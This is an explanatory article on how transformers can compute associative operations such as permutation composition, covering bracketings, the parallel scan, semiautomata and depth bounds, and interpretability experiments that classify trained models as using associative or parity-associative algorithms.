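# Balanced and sequential groupings of associative computations inside transformers

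## What does it mean to group the same computation in different ways?

An operation that combines two things into one is associative if (ab)c = a(bc) for all a, b and c, so that the placement of brackets doesn't change the result. Addition is associative, and so is joining pieces of text end to end. Subtraction is not, because (9 − 4) − 3 is 2 while 9 − (4 − 3) is 8. Many tasks that involve keeping track of something amount to repeating one associative operation along a sequence. Examples are following a simple machine through its states, working out where a series of shuffles leaves a row of objects, deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and passing carries along a long addition.

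Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, can learn tasks of this kind. Since the grouping doesn't affect the answer, a transformer can get the right answer by combining the steps one at a time from the left, by combining neighbours in pairs and then combining the pairs, or by using some other grouping. Nobody can tell from the answer alone which grouping it used.

### Brackets and order

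Associativity means that moving the brackets doesn't change the result, so (ab)c = a(bc). This is different from commutativity, the property that ab = ba. Addition has both properties, but composing permutations, which are rearrangements of a fixed set of objects, is associative and generally not commutative. Permutations are therefore a good test case, because their order matters and a network can't find the result just by counting how often each one occurs.

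In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) write a permutation of five objects as five digits, where each digit gives the new place of the object in that position. The permutation 42315 therefore swaps the first and fourth objects, turning ABCDE into DBCAE. Their example next applies 12534, which moves the third object to fifth place, the fourth to third and the fifth to fourth, giving DBAEC. The single permutation 32514 has the same effect as applying these two in sequence. Applying 12534 first and 42315 second turns ABCDE into EBDAC instead.

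So the order of the permutations matters, but how we bracket them doesn't. A series of permutations moves each object from place to place, and the brackets only determine which consecutive moves we combine first. The same argument works for functions of any kind, reversible or not.

(The law holds for exact operations. A computer's rounded addition breaks it slightly: with four binary digits of precision, (1 + 1) + 16 gives 18, but 1 + (1 + 16) gives 16, because 17 does not fit and rounds down. Permutations involve no rounding.)

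### Five ways to combine four elements

A grouping is a choice of brackets, and it corresponds to a binary tree with the elements as leaves. The sequential grouping ((ab)c)d gives a lopsided tree, which multiplies a by b, then the product by c, then that result by d. The balanced grouping (ab)(cd) multiplies a by b and c by d in separate branches, then multiplies the two products at the top.

Both groupings use three combinations. In the sequential grouping, each combination after the first needs the result of the one before it, whereas in the balanced grouping the first two can happen at the same time. The depth of a grouping is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps, which is 3 for the sequential grouping and 2 for the balanced one.

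To see the intermediate values, let a and b be the two permutations above, let c be 21345, which swaps the objects in the first two places, and let d be 12354, which swaps those in the last two. Every grouping ends at 31425, the row BDACE. On the way there they differ:

| Grouping | Intermediate products | Their values | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ((ab)c)d | ab, abc | 32514, 31524 | 3 |
| (a(bc))d | bc, abc | 21534, 31524 | 3 |
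| (ab)(cd) | ab, cd | 32514, 21354 | 2 |
| a((bc)d) | bc, bcd | 21534, 21435 | 3 |
| a(b(cd)) | cd, bcd | 21354, 21435 | 3 |

The sequential grouping produces only prefix products, which combine everything from the first element up to some point. Each one gives the row's arrangement at that point, which is DBAEC after two permutations and BDAEC after three. The balanced grouping also needs cd, a segment product, which covers a block that starts after the first element. Its value, 21354, describes what the last two permutations would do to any row of five objects, whatever their order. The row itself never has the arrangement 21354 during the run.

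Every grouping of n elements takes n − 1 combinations. The sequential grouping has depth n − 1, while the balanced one has depth of about log₂ n. For 1,024 elements, the depths are 1,023 and 10.

There are many groupings besides the sequential and balanced ones. The last combination joins two parts of the sequence, split at one of n − 1 places, and each part has its own groupings, so four elements have 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5 groupings. In general, n elements have (2n − 2)! / (n! (n − 1)!) groupings, which is a Catalan number. Eight elements have 429 groupings and sixteen have 9,694,845. Of the 429, one has the minimum depth of 3, and 64 have the maximum depth of 7. The sequential and balanced groupings are the easiest to describe, but a trained network need not follow either exactly.

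### States and functions

Permutations combine with one another directly, but most tracking tasks combine a state with an input, so it is less obvious what the associative operation is.

The standard model of such a task is a semiautomaton. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, define it as a finite set of states Q, a finite set of input symbols Σ, and a rule δ that gives the next state from the current state and the current symbol:

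q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

Parity, the smallest interesting case, has two states, 0 and 1. The symbol 0 leaves the state unchanged and the symbol 1 flips it, so a machine that starts in state 0 ends in state 1 exactly when it has read an odd number of ones.

δ takes a state and a symbol, so it cannot combine the third symbol with the fourth, and the computation cannot be regrouped directly. If we fix the symbol and let the state vary, each symbol becomes a function from states to states, and two such functions can be composed by applying one after the other. Running the machine on a sequence means composing the functions of its symbols in order and applying the result to the starting state. Function composition is associative, so for every semiautomaton, the functions can be grouped in any way without changing the result.

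A corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, is a small version of the "gridworld" that Liu and colleagues use. The symbol R moves a walker one cell to the right and L moves the walker one cell to the left, unless a wall is in the way. Each symbol is a function, which we can write as a list of where walkers starting in cells 0 to 4 end up. R is (1, 2, 3, 4, 4), since a walker in cell 4 stays put, and L is (0, 0, 1, 2, 3). R followed by L is (0, 1, 2, 3, 3), and L followed by R is (1, 1, 2, 3, 4). A walker who starts in cell 4 therefore finishes in cell 3 if R comes first and in cell 4 if L comes first.

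Suppose the sequence has a hundred moves. Someone working from the left only has to remember which of the five cells the walker is in. To work on the second fifty moves at the same time as the first fifty, they need an answer ready for each of the five cells, because they don't yet know where the walker will be at the halfway point. Those five answers make up a function from cells to cells. Each answer can be any of the five cells, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible functions.

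The two groupings differ mainly in what they have to store. The sequential grouping can apply each new symbol to the current state and keep only the result. The balanced grouping has to store segment products, which are functions from states to states. With five states there are 3,125 such functions, 625 times as many as there are states, but storing one takes only five times as many bits (about 11.6 rather than 2.3). Liu and colleagues represent a state as a column of zeros with a single one in it, and a symbol as a square matrix of zeros and ones. Working from the left then means multiplying a matrix by a column at every step, while merging two segments means multiplying two matrices.

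A five-state machine can produce at most 3,125 functions, and some machines produce far fewer. If the corridor has the symbols L, R and "stay", only 35 functions arise, because any series of moves amounts to a shift with some cells merged at the ends. If every symbol is reversible, each function is a permutation of the five states, so there are at most 120. Parity has only as many functions as states, since its two states give rise to just "keep" and "flip".

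For the task they study, Li and colleagues define the state after some number of permutations as the product of those permutations. States and segment products are therefore both permutations, and there are 120 possible values of each when there are five objects to rearrange. A prefix product such as 32514 gives the current place of each object, while a segment product such as 21354 gives the effect of a stretch of the sequence, not the current state.

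### What a transformer has to work with

A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols, each at its own position. It turns every token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the changing list at each position the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so after any layer the stream is the sum of the token's original numbers and everything the layers have added so far. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for instance, has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

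Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to each position it can read from and copies in information in proportion to those weights. The second part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. Roughly, attention brings the pieces to a position, and the MLP can combine them there.

Most language models use causal attention, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The last position is the only one with access to the whole input. A network can therefore compute the product cd at the position of d or later, but not at the position of c.

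If a, b, c and d are at four positions in a network and each layer can do one combination per position, the sequential grouping takes three layers and the balanced grouping takes two. In the sequential grouping, b's position fetches a and forms ab in the first layer, c's position fetches ab and forms abc in the second, and d's position fetches abc and forms abcd in the third. In the balanced grouping, b's position forms ab in the first layer while d's position fetches c and forms cd. In the second layer, d's position fetches ab and forms abcd.

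Here depth means the number of layers, which is fixed when someone designs the model, regardless of input length. GPT-3, which Elhage and colleagues give as an example of a large model, has 96 layers. If each layer can do one round of pairwise combinations, the sequential grouping needs all 96 layers to combine 97 elements, while the balanced grouping needs seven. This limit applies to a single pass through the layers, and a model that writes intermediate results as text and reads them back gets a new pass for each token it writes. One round per layer is also a simplification, because an attention head can average over many positions at once, which for some operations removes the need for a tree of pairwise steps.

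### Tools for finding out

To learn which intermediate values a network computes, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers in its residual streams and other parts during a run. Two methods are common for this.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some quantity, such as the current state, from a model's activations or attention weights. If the probe succeeds on inputs it was not trained on, the activations or attention weights contain information about that quantity, but the model may not use it.

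Activation patching tests whether a model uses particular activations to produce its answer. Researchers run the model on two inputs that call for different answers and copy some of the activations from the first run into the second. If this shifts the second run towards the first run's answer, the model was relying on those activations. Li and colleagues do this with pairs of sequences that differ only in their first permutation.

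With either method, the researcher has to decide beforehand what to look for. A researcher who probes only for prefix products will not find cd, even if the network represents it clearly.

Evaluating a model involves the same sort of decision. A reference tree is the tree of steps that an evaluator considers correct and compares with the structure recovered from the model. For example, in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) assume that a "reasoning tree" describes how to get from the given statements to the answer, and they use a probe to test how much of that tree they can recover from the model's attention weights. An associative operation has no single correct tree. Four elements can be grouped into five trees, all valid, and an evaluator who uses ((ab)c)d because it follows reading order has chosen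 one of them.

Which grouping do transformers use when they learn these tasks, and does it matter to someone judging whether a model reached its answer soundly?

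## Why would a network with few layers regroup a long computation?

If each layer can perform one combination per position, a network that combines 100 elements from left to right needs 99 layers. A network that uses a balanced grouping needs seven, because each layer roughly halves the number of remaining blocks. Doubling the sequence to 200 elements adds 100 layers to the first network and one to the second.

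These numbers are for the final product only. A model that tracks a state usually has to output it after every step, which means computing all 100 prefix products. A balanced tree over eight elements a₀ to a₇ computes the prefixes a₀a₁, a₀a₁a₂a₃ and the full product, but not a₀a₁a₂. A separate tree for each position would produce every prefix. The scan, a parallel algorithm that Daniel Hillis and Guy Steele described in 1986, does this in the same number of rounds by letting the trees share branches.

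### The scan on eight elements

Let h(t, l) be the value at position t after layer l. Before the first layer each position holds its own element, so h(t, 0) = a_t. In layer l, each position fetches the value from 2^(l−1) places to its left and puts it in front of its own:

h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l − 1) · h(t, l − 1)

The distances are 1, 2, 4 and so on. The two blocks are neighbours of equal size, so h(t, l) is the product of the last 2^l elements up to position t. Near the start of the sequence, where there are fewer than 2^l elements, the block begins at a₀. In the table, 2–5 stands for the product a₂a₃a₄a₅.

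| Position | Start | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1–2 | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2–3 | 0–3 | 0–3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3–4 | 1–4 | 0–4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4–5 | 2–5 | 0–5 |
| 6 | 6 | 5–6 | 3–6 | 0–6 |
| 7 | 7 | 6–7 | 4–7 | 0–7 |

Position 7 ends up with ((a₀a₁)(a₂a₃))((a₄a₅)(a₆a₇)), which is the balanced grouping. Position 6 ends up with (a₀(a₁a₂))((a₃a₄)(a₅a₆)). Each position in the scan therefore has its own tree, and neighbouring positions can bracket the same early elements differently.

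The scan also takes more combinations than the chain. It makes 7 + 6 + 4 = 17 to produce all eight prefix products, while the chain, working from the left, makes seven. A transformer runs every layer at every position anyway, so the extra combinations require no additional layers.

A position should stop combining once its block reaches a₀. Li and colleagues, whose notation this is, have position t combine while l ≤ log₂(t + 1) and copy its value forward after that. The bound should be rounded up to a whole number, giving l ≤ ⌈log₂(t + 1)⌉. At t = 2, log₂ 3 is about 1.58, so under the printed rule the position combines in layer 1, which gives a₁a₂, and then stops without reaching a₀. With the rounding, it combines again in layer 2 and gets a₀a₁a₂. Of the eight positions, the printed rule gives the right product only at 0, 1, 3 and 7, where t + 1 is a power of two. The corrected rule has each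 position combine for as long as there is a position to fetch from. The error is in the pseudocode, and the algorithm the paper describes in words is the scan.

### A transformer that runs the scan

To carry out the scan, a transformer layer has to fetch one particular earlier value and combine it with the local one. Liu and colleagues prove that this is possible for every semiautomaton. Their construction stores a function from states to states at each position, as a list with one entry per state, so the corridor move R is (1, 2, 3, 4, 4). One attention head reads the function at the current position and another reads the function 2^(l−1) places back. To locate that earlier position, the construction labels positions with points on a circle, where a fixed rotation takes any position's label to the label 2^(l−1) places earlier.

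The MLP then composes the two functions. A lookup table would need a row for every pair of functions, which is 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 rows for five states. The construction in the proof uses far fewer units, on the order of m² for m states, because it handles the list one entry at a time. If the earlier function sends state 2 to state 4, a unit for that pairing switches on and outputs the state that the later function sends state 4 to.

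The proof needs no stopping rule because it adds extra positions before the start of the sequence, each holding the function that sends every state to the starting state. Every real position therefore ends with a function that returns the current state for any input state. For m states and a sequence of length T, the network has ⌈log₂ T⌉ layers and 2m + 2 numbers at each position. With five states and 100 steps, it has seven layers and twelve numbers at each position.

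The small width matters because a network can easily save depth by being enormously wide. It could memorise the answer to every possible input sequence. It could also do 10,000 steps in 100 layers by treating each run of 100 symbols as a single step, but with two possible symbols there are 2¹⁰⁰ such runs. Liu and colleagues exclude these cases by looking only for shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially, that is, no faster than some fixed power of the sequence length and the number of states.

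### Machines that need no tree

Parity is the simplest machine that doesn't need a tree, because one layer can count the ones across all positions and check whether the count is odd.

A less obvious case, also from Liu and colleagues, is a walker on a ring of S places with two symbols, "advance" and "reverse". Order matters here, because advancing and then reversing leaves the walker in a different place from reversing and then advancing. Two rounds of counting are still enough. The first counts the reversals before each position, which gives the walker's direction there. The second adds 1 for each forward advance, subtracts 1 for each backward advance, and takes the remainder after dividing by S. For advance, advance, reverse, advance, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

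The Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965 generalises this trick. It breaks a semiautomaton down into a line of simpler machines, each of which reads the original input and the states of the machines before it. For a class of semiautomata called solvable, two kinds of simple machine are enough: counters that keep a remainder, and memory units that keep the last symbol written to them. A transformer can run a counter in one layer by summing over all earlier positions, and a memory unit in one layer by attending to the most recent write. The number of machines depends on the number of states and not on the length of the sequence, so a longer sequence doesn't need a deeper network.

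Liu and colleagues give these bounds, where O(x) means at most some constant times x:

| Semiautomata | Depth | Width of the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Any, with m states | ⌈log₂ T⌉ | O(m²) |
| Solvable, with m states | O(m² log m) | m^O(2^m) + 2^O(m log m) · T |
| Corridor of n cells | 2 | O(T) |

A constant depth need not be a small one. If we take the constant factor to be 1, five states give m² log₂ m ≈ 58 layers, and the scan would need a sequence of about 2⁵⁸ elements before it took as many. These are worst-case bounds, though, and particular machines can do much better, as the ring does. The corridor takes two layers however long it is. The proof finds the last moment when the walker stood at an end wall, after which no move can have been blocked, so that the later moves simply add up. (It uses an extra operation that picks out a maximum. Without this, the MLP has to be deeper or much wider.)

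### Why five objects are harder than four

Solvability is a condition on the reversible part of a machine, and it can be illustrated with permutations. Suppose we apply a permutation a, then a permutation b, then undo a, then undo b. This leaves some rearrangement unless ab = ba, in which case everything returns to its place.

The leftovers from a set of permutations, along with everything made by combining them, form a new set, and the same procedure can be applied to that set. The original set is solvable if repeating the procedure eventually leaves only the permutation that moves nothing. The 24 permutations of four objects shrink to 12, then 4, then 1. The 120 permutations of five objects shrink to 60, a set called A5, and then stay at 60. Each reduction removes a part in which order doesn't matter, and counters can handle that part, but A5 has no such part to remove.

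A semiautomaton is solvable if every group of reversible functions inside it is solvable. Liu and colleagues say the smallest unsolvable semiautomaton has 60 states, but 60 is the number of permutations in the group A5. A semiautomaton that tracks one object through five places has only five states, and its moves can generate all 60 permutations.

The paper uses circuit complexity, the study of what networks of simple logic gates can compute, to show that no cleverer construction of constant depth is likely to work for such machines. The argument involves two classes of problems, TC0 and NC1. Circuits for TC0 have a fixed number of layers, whatever the input length, but each gate may read any number of inputs and can, for example, take a majority vote among them. Circuits for NC1 have gates that read only a few inputs each, but the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input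 length. In both classes, the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length. NC1 contains everything in TC0, and researchers generally expect it to contain more, though nobody has proved that it does.

A transformer of fixed depth is on the TC0 side, since a head can read the whole sequence but the number of layers doesn't grow with its length. A balanced tree is on the NC1 side. In 1986 David Barrington proved that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. His proof uses the sequence a, b, undo a, undo b. One input bit decides whether a and its undoing are present, and a second bit does the same for b. If either bit is 0, whatever remains cancels out, and if both are 1, a rearrangement is left over, so the sequence computes "and". With five objects, a rearrangement can be left over at every level of nesting, so one can nest these sequences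 to any depth and rebuild a whole NC1 circuit as a list of permutations.

If a fixed-depth transformer could compose such lists at every length, TC0 would therefore contain all of NC1. Liu and colleagues state that, unless TC0 = NC1, no transformer with constant depth, polynomial width and O(log T) bits of precision can simulate any non-solvable semiautomaton at all lengths T, so logarithmic depth is probably the smallest that works for these machines.

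### One set of weights for all lengths

The transformer that runs the scan in this proof differs for each length, because the rotation between position labels depends on T. It also omits the residual connections that real transformers have. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) removes both restrictions. Its transformer runs the same block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times on an input of length n, then runs nine final layers. The weights are the same for every n. The network decides whether a string belongs to a given regular language, meaning a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise.

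Reusing a block complicates the construction. The residual stream only accumulates, so old values must be subtracted before their space can be reused. The block also has to compute which positions are active in the current round, and the proof develops a way to divide small integers inside a transformer to do this. If each layer can have its own weights, some of this work is unnecessary and 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough.

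For 100 symbols, that makes 33 layers, or 65 with the repeated block. The earlier figure of seven assumed that one layer could do a whole round of combining, but here a round takes four layers, or eight with the repeated block. By the same formula, 32 layers can handle up to 64 symbols, and 80 layers can handle up to 262,144. The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it ignores the rounding in the formula, while a corollary with cautious rounding gives about 54 and 220,000.

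Merrill and Sabharwal also show that width is a poor substitute for depth. A fixed-depth transformer remains in TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the input length n, and so does one that writes only about log n intermediate tokens before answering.

They then trained transformers to compose permutations from A5, on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 elements, and recorded how far into a sequence the best model of each size kept at least 95% accuracy. For models of 6 to 24 layers, the depth needed for length n was close to 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8. Doubling the length therefore requires about five more layers, compared with four in the construction. At a fixed depth of six layers, doubling the width extended the length by only about seven elements. The depth result would be expected if the networks merged blocks, but accuracy alone doesn't show which products they computed. The width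 result is based on four widths, which is little evidence that the required width grows exponentially with length.

### Following a chain of pointers

Some tasks seem to require working one step at a time because each step determines where the next begins. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) study one such task in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*. Starting from the last letter of a string, the model finds the previous occurrence of the same letter, moves to the letter just after it, and repeats this k times. In baebcabebdea, the first hop goes from the final a to the b after the previous a, and the second goes from that b to the c after the previous b.

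The second hop depends on where the first one lands, but all positions can find their own first hops at the same time. If each position then looks up the hop stored at its target, it knows where two hops lead, and repeating this gives four hops, then eight. This works because a hop is a function from positions to positions, and the task is to compose that function with itself. Composition is associative, so the hops can again be grouped in any way. Sanford and colleagues prove that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers (here rounding down) with one attention head each are enough for k hops, so six layers are enough for sixteen hops.

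They also prove that the depth has to grow with log k if the network is not too wide, assuming an unproved conjecture about parallel computing. The conjecture is that a group of machines with limited memory needs on the order of log N rounds of messages to tell a single ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2.

In the paper's experiments, training did find solutions of this depth. Four-layer networks managed up to 4 hops, five-layer networks up to 8, and six-layer networks up to 16. Their attention patterns closely matched the intermediate hops in the proof. The paper leaves open why training succeeds here.

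### A proof about training

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, do prove something about training, for a much simpler network. It has two layers of weights and no attention, receives k elements of a group all at once, and has to output their product. (A group is a set of reversible operations, such as the permutations of five objects, in which combining any two gives another member of the set.)

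The paper proves that if the weights start close to zero, the network learns the product in stages. Each stage adds one of the group's irreducible representations, which are basic patterns that combine to form any function on the group, much as pure tones combine to form a sound. The way the inputs encode the group elements determines which pattern comes next. The proof assumes that once neurons have taken up a pattern, they keep it while the error falls. Experiments with small starting weights support this assumption, but the paper doesn't prove it in general.

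A network of this kind pays for its lack of depth in width. Each hidden neuron adds up its inputs and applies a power to the sum, which produces the product the network needs along with many terms that it doesn't. Other neurons have to cancel those terms. For two inputs this is cheap, since

z₁z₂ = ((z₁ + z₂)² − (z₁ − z₂)²) / 4

needs just two neurons. For k inputs, with neurons that take the kth power, isolating the product takes at least 2^(k−1) of them. For addition of remainders modulo 5, the full construction has 12 neurons when k is 2, 11,264 when k is 10 and about 22 million when k is 20.

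Combining only two elements at a time avoids this growth. Marchetti and colleagues build larger networks from a two-layer network that multiplies two elements. For the sequential grouping, they build a recurrent network that reads the elements one by one and carries a running product forward. It needs about k steps, and its width doesn't depend on k. For the balanced grouping, they build a network with log₂ k layers that merges neighbouring pairs. They set the weights by hand in both cases. Trained recurrent networks showed some of the same structure, but the researchers say much more evidence is needed to establish that training reliably finds such solutions. The proof about training covers only the network that takes in all k elements at once and has no intermediate products to group.

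### What limited depth leaves open

The theorems about transformers establish which computations some choice of weights can carry out at a given depth. Training may arrive at different weights. Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers that simulate semiautomata accurately, but they don't claim that these networks use the constructions in their proofs.

A 32-layer network that performs one combination per layer can run a chain of up to 33 elements, so a lack of layers is no reason to regroup inputs this short. Longer inputs require another method, which could be a scan, a tree whose branches are short chains, a set of counters if the machine is solvable, or an approximate rule that fails on rare inputs.

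Each exact method also has a maximum length in a network of fixed size. A scan with seven layers covers 128 elements, and at the next position its product no longer includes a₀. Counters don't need more layers for longer sequences, but the MLP has to output the correct remainder for every total that can occur, so the width of the solvable construction depends on T.

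## Do trained transformers compose permutations in a balanced tree?

After their proofs, Liu and colleagues trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers, built like the language model GPT-2, to simulate 19 semiautomata. The transformers had to output the state after each of 100 random symbols. Every training batch was new, and even with only two symbols there are more than 10³⁰ sequences of this length, so a network couldn't succeed by memorising them.

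For every semiautomaton, the best of 20 training runs at some depth got more than 99% of the states right. Two layers were enough for parity and for a corridor of nine cells. On S3, the permutations of three objects, the best run got 47.4% with three layers and 100% with five. On S5, the 120 permutations of five objects, the best run needed thirteen layers to pass 99%. The median run on parity passed 99% only at 16 layers, compared with two for the best run, and accuracy sometimes fell later in training.

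These depths don't follow the theory closely. A5, which is unsolvable, took seven layers to pass 99%, while A4, the corresponding set of 12 permutations of four objects, took ten even though it is solvable. Liu and colleagues point out that the labels for a larger group carry more information, which may make the group easier to learn.

The results don't fit a simple chain or a simple scan either. If each layer does one combination per position, a chain of L layers gets the first L + 1 states right and a scan gets the first 2^L. On sequences of 100 symbols, this gives the following shares of correct states, next to the best runs:

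| Layers | Chain | Scan | Best run on A5 | Best run on S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 12.5% | 7.9% |
| 4 | 5% | 16% | 46.7% | 19.7% |
| 7 | 8% | 100% | 100% | 32.8% |
| 10 | 11% | 100% | 100% | 94.8% |
| 13 | 14% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |

On both A5 and S5, the networks end up far above what a sequential chain would achieve. On A5, the shallow networks also beat the scan, so they were either combining more than two elements per layer or guessing well just beyond the states they could compute. Combining more than two is plausible because the inputs were drawn from only three different permutations for A5 and eight for S5, and a layer could memorise the products of short runs. On S5, however, seven-layer networks fall far short of a scan.

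Liu and colleagues also tested the networks on inputs unlike the training data. In the parity training data, about half of the symbols were ones. Accuracy fell as the share of ones moved away from half, and the networks did poorly on totals of ones that were rare in training. A network that counts the ones and then looks up whether the total is odd would fail in the same way. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Randomly shifting the position labels during training, so that they included the labels needed for longer sequences, reduced this drop but didn't eliminate it. Recurrent networks performed perfectly on both tests, as did transformers trained to write out their intermediate states. Recurrent networks also did better on S5 when most of the correct states were missing from the training data.

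The researchers looked at the attention patterns of a few networks. In one trained on the corridor, a first-layer head spread its attention evenly, as it would to add up the moves. Heads in the fourth layer attended to the last time the walker stood at an end wall. Both patterns match their proof for the corridor. The researchers make no such claim about networks trained on permutations.

### Li, Guo and Andreas's experiment

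Li and colleagues did look inside models trained on permutations. They generated one million different sequences of 100 permutations for S3 and for S5, and used 90% for training and the rest for analysis. After each permutation a_t the model had to output the current state s_t. The training loss adds up the errors at all 100 positions:

L = −Σ log p(s_t | a₀ … a_t), for t from 0 to 99

A model therefore has to produce every prefix product.

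Most of the experiments start from Pythia-160M, a language model with 12 layers and about 160 million weights, pretrained on ordinary text. Li and colleagues trained it for 20 passes over the permutation data. They repeated the training with other sizes of Pythia and with GPT-2 models, starting from pretrained or random weights, and with up to 12 orderings of the data.

Li and colleagues then set out four algorithms that a transformer might use, and worked out each one's signature, meaning what patching and probing should reveal if the transformer uses it. In the sequential algorithm, each position adds its own permutation to its left neighbour's prefix product once that product is available. The parallel algorithm computes all states in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. This is possible for S3 because its permutations behave like the walker on a ring of three places,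 for which two rounds of counting are enough. The associative algorithm is the scan. The parity-associative algorithm, which they had not seen proposed before, combines a count with a scan.

### What patching and probing should find

In the main patching experiment, the researchers change the first permutation, a₀, run the model on the altered sequence, and patch in the original activations at one layer for all positions up to some position t. If this restores the original answer, those positions still held information about a₀ that the model goes on to use.

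To measure the change, let LD be the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the altered sequence's answer. The score is

(LD after patching − LD on the altered sequence) / (LD on the original sequence − LD on the altered sequence)

A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the original answer, and 0 means it had no effect. If LD is −4 on the altered sequence, 4 on the original and 0 after patching, the score is 0.5.

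Information about a₀ moves to the right faster in the scan than in the chain. With eight elements at positions 0 to 7, the chain needs the value at position 1 after one layer, position 2 after two and position 3 after three. The scan needs the values at positions 1, 3 and 7 after the same layers. A patch that stops short of the required position has no effect on the final answer.

For the second test, Li and colleagues trained linear probes to read the state s_t from the activations at position t. The number of readable states grows by one with each layer in the chain and doubles with each layer in the scan.

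| After layer | Chain: patch must reach position | Chain: readable states | Scan: patch must reach position | Scan: readable states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 of 8 | 0 | 1 of 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 of 8 | 1 | 2 of 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 of 8 | 3 | 4 of 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 of 8 | 7 | 8 of 8 |

For T elements, Li and colleagues give the readable share after layer l as l/T for the chain and 2^l/T for the scan. The chain's share is more precisely (l + 1)/T, since the first state needs no combining. With 100 elements and six layers, the share is about 7% for the chain and 64% for the scan.

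Unlike both of these, a parallel algorithm would make all the states readable at about the same layer, and patching after that layer would have no effect unless it included the last position.

### Parity first, then a scan

Every permutation can be built up from swaps of two objects. It is odd if this takes an odd number of swaps and even otherwise. The permutation 42315 is a single swap, so it is odd, while 12534 takes two swaps and is even. The parity of a product is the sum of the parities, with the remainder taken after dividing by two:

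ε(a₀ … a_t) = ε(a₀) + … + ε(a_t) mod 2

A model can therefore find the parity of every state by counting odd permutations, regardless of their order. Knowing the parity leaves three of the six possible states in S3, and 60 of the 120 in S5. In the parity-associative algorithm, the model computes parity in its early layers and uses a scan to find the remaining information, which Li and colleagues call the parity complement.

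The pseudocode does not specify how the model combines two complements. For S3, we can fill this in by writing each permutation as an optional swap followed by a rotation of the three objects by r places. If a block with rotation r₁ precedes one with rotation r₂, the combined rotation is r₁ + r₂ when the later block is even and r₂ − r₁ when it is odd. The model can get the later block's parity by comparing the prefix parities at the two positions it is merging, so it has the information it needs for a scan.

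But on S3, a model that has found the parity of every prefix in parallel doesn't need to scan for the complement. It could use the parities to give each rotation the right sign, then add up all the rotations in one more count. Finding the parities is already half of this constant-depth method, and finishing with a scan is slower.

The patching signature of this algorithm depends on the pair of sequences. If their final states have the same parity, only the complement has to change, and the pattern should resemble a scan's. If the parities differ, a patch made after the parity layers is too late to correct the parity, even if it restores the complement. Averaging over both kinds of pair should give a middle region in which patching restores about half of the answer. A parity probe should also reach 100% accuracy at an early layer, well before the state probe.

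### Two kinds of model

Li and colleagues found that trained models fell into two groups on both S3 and S5. One group had the patching and probing signatures of the scan, and the other had those of the parity-associative algorithm. Patching and probing always gave the same classification for a given model. Models that differed only in the order of their training data could end up in different groups.

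In both groups of models, the accuracy of the state probe rose roughly exponentially with depth. In the parity-associative models, a probe could read the parity from early or middle layers. On S3, a probe at around the second layer gave the correct state a probability of about one third, as expected if it could read only the parity. In the associative models, a probe could read the parity only from the last layer or not at all.

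Attention patterns also differed between the parity-associative and associative models. The parity-associative models had "parity heads" in their early layers, which attended mainly to odd permutations. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones. The highest score in a parity-associative model was 90.1% on S3 and 83.6% on S5, compared with 3.3% and 5.9% in associative models.

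The models also represented the states differently. In parity-associative models trained on S3, the six states formed a triangular prism, with the three even states on one triangular face and the three odd states on the other. The structure was less regular on S5, where the visible clusters depended on parity and on where one of the five objects ended up, and two of that object's five possible positions shared a cluster.

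Neither associative nor parity-associative models worked at every length. Li and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell below 98% near the length of the training sequences and dropped steeply beyond it. Associative models failed on the state and its parity at the same length, while parity-associative models still got the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the state right. Associative models generally handled longer sequences than parity-associative models did.

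No model had the signature of the chain. This was largely predictable without patching, since a 12-layer model that adds one element per layer can reach only 13 of the 100 states. The experiment is more informative about faster chains. A chain that added about nine elements per layer could finish in 12 layers, but the number of readable states would grow linearly with depth rather than exponentially.

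It is more surprising that the models didn't learn a fully parallel method on S3, because a constant-depth solution exists, they had enough layers for it, and some learned its first half.

### Why a model learns one or the other

Parity-associative models learned the parity along the whole sequence early in training, and only then learned the states. Associative models improved on both at the same time and tended to reach a lower loss faster.

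Li and colleagues could therefore use accuracy at different sequence lengths to classify many models after 10,000 training steps, without patching and probing each one. GPT-2 models divided about evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if pretrained and the parity-associative algorithm if trained from random weights. Model size made little difference.

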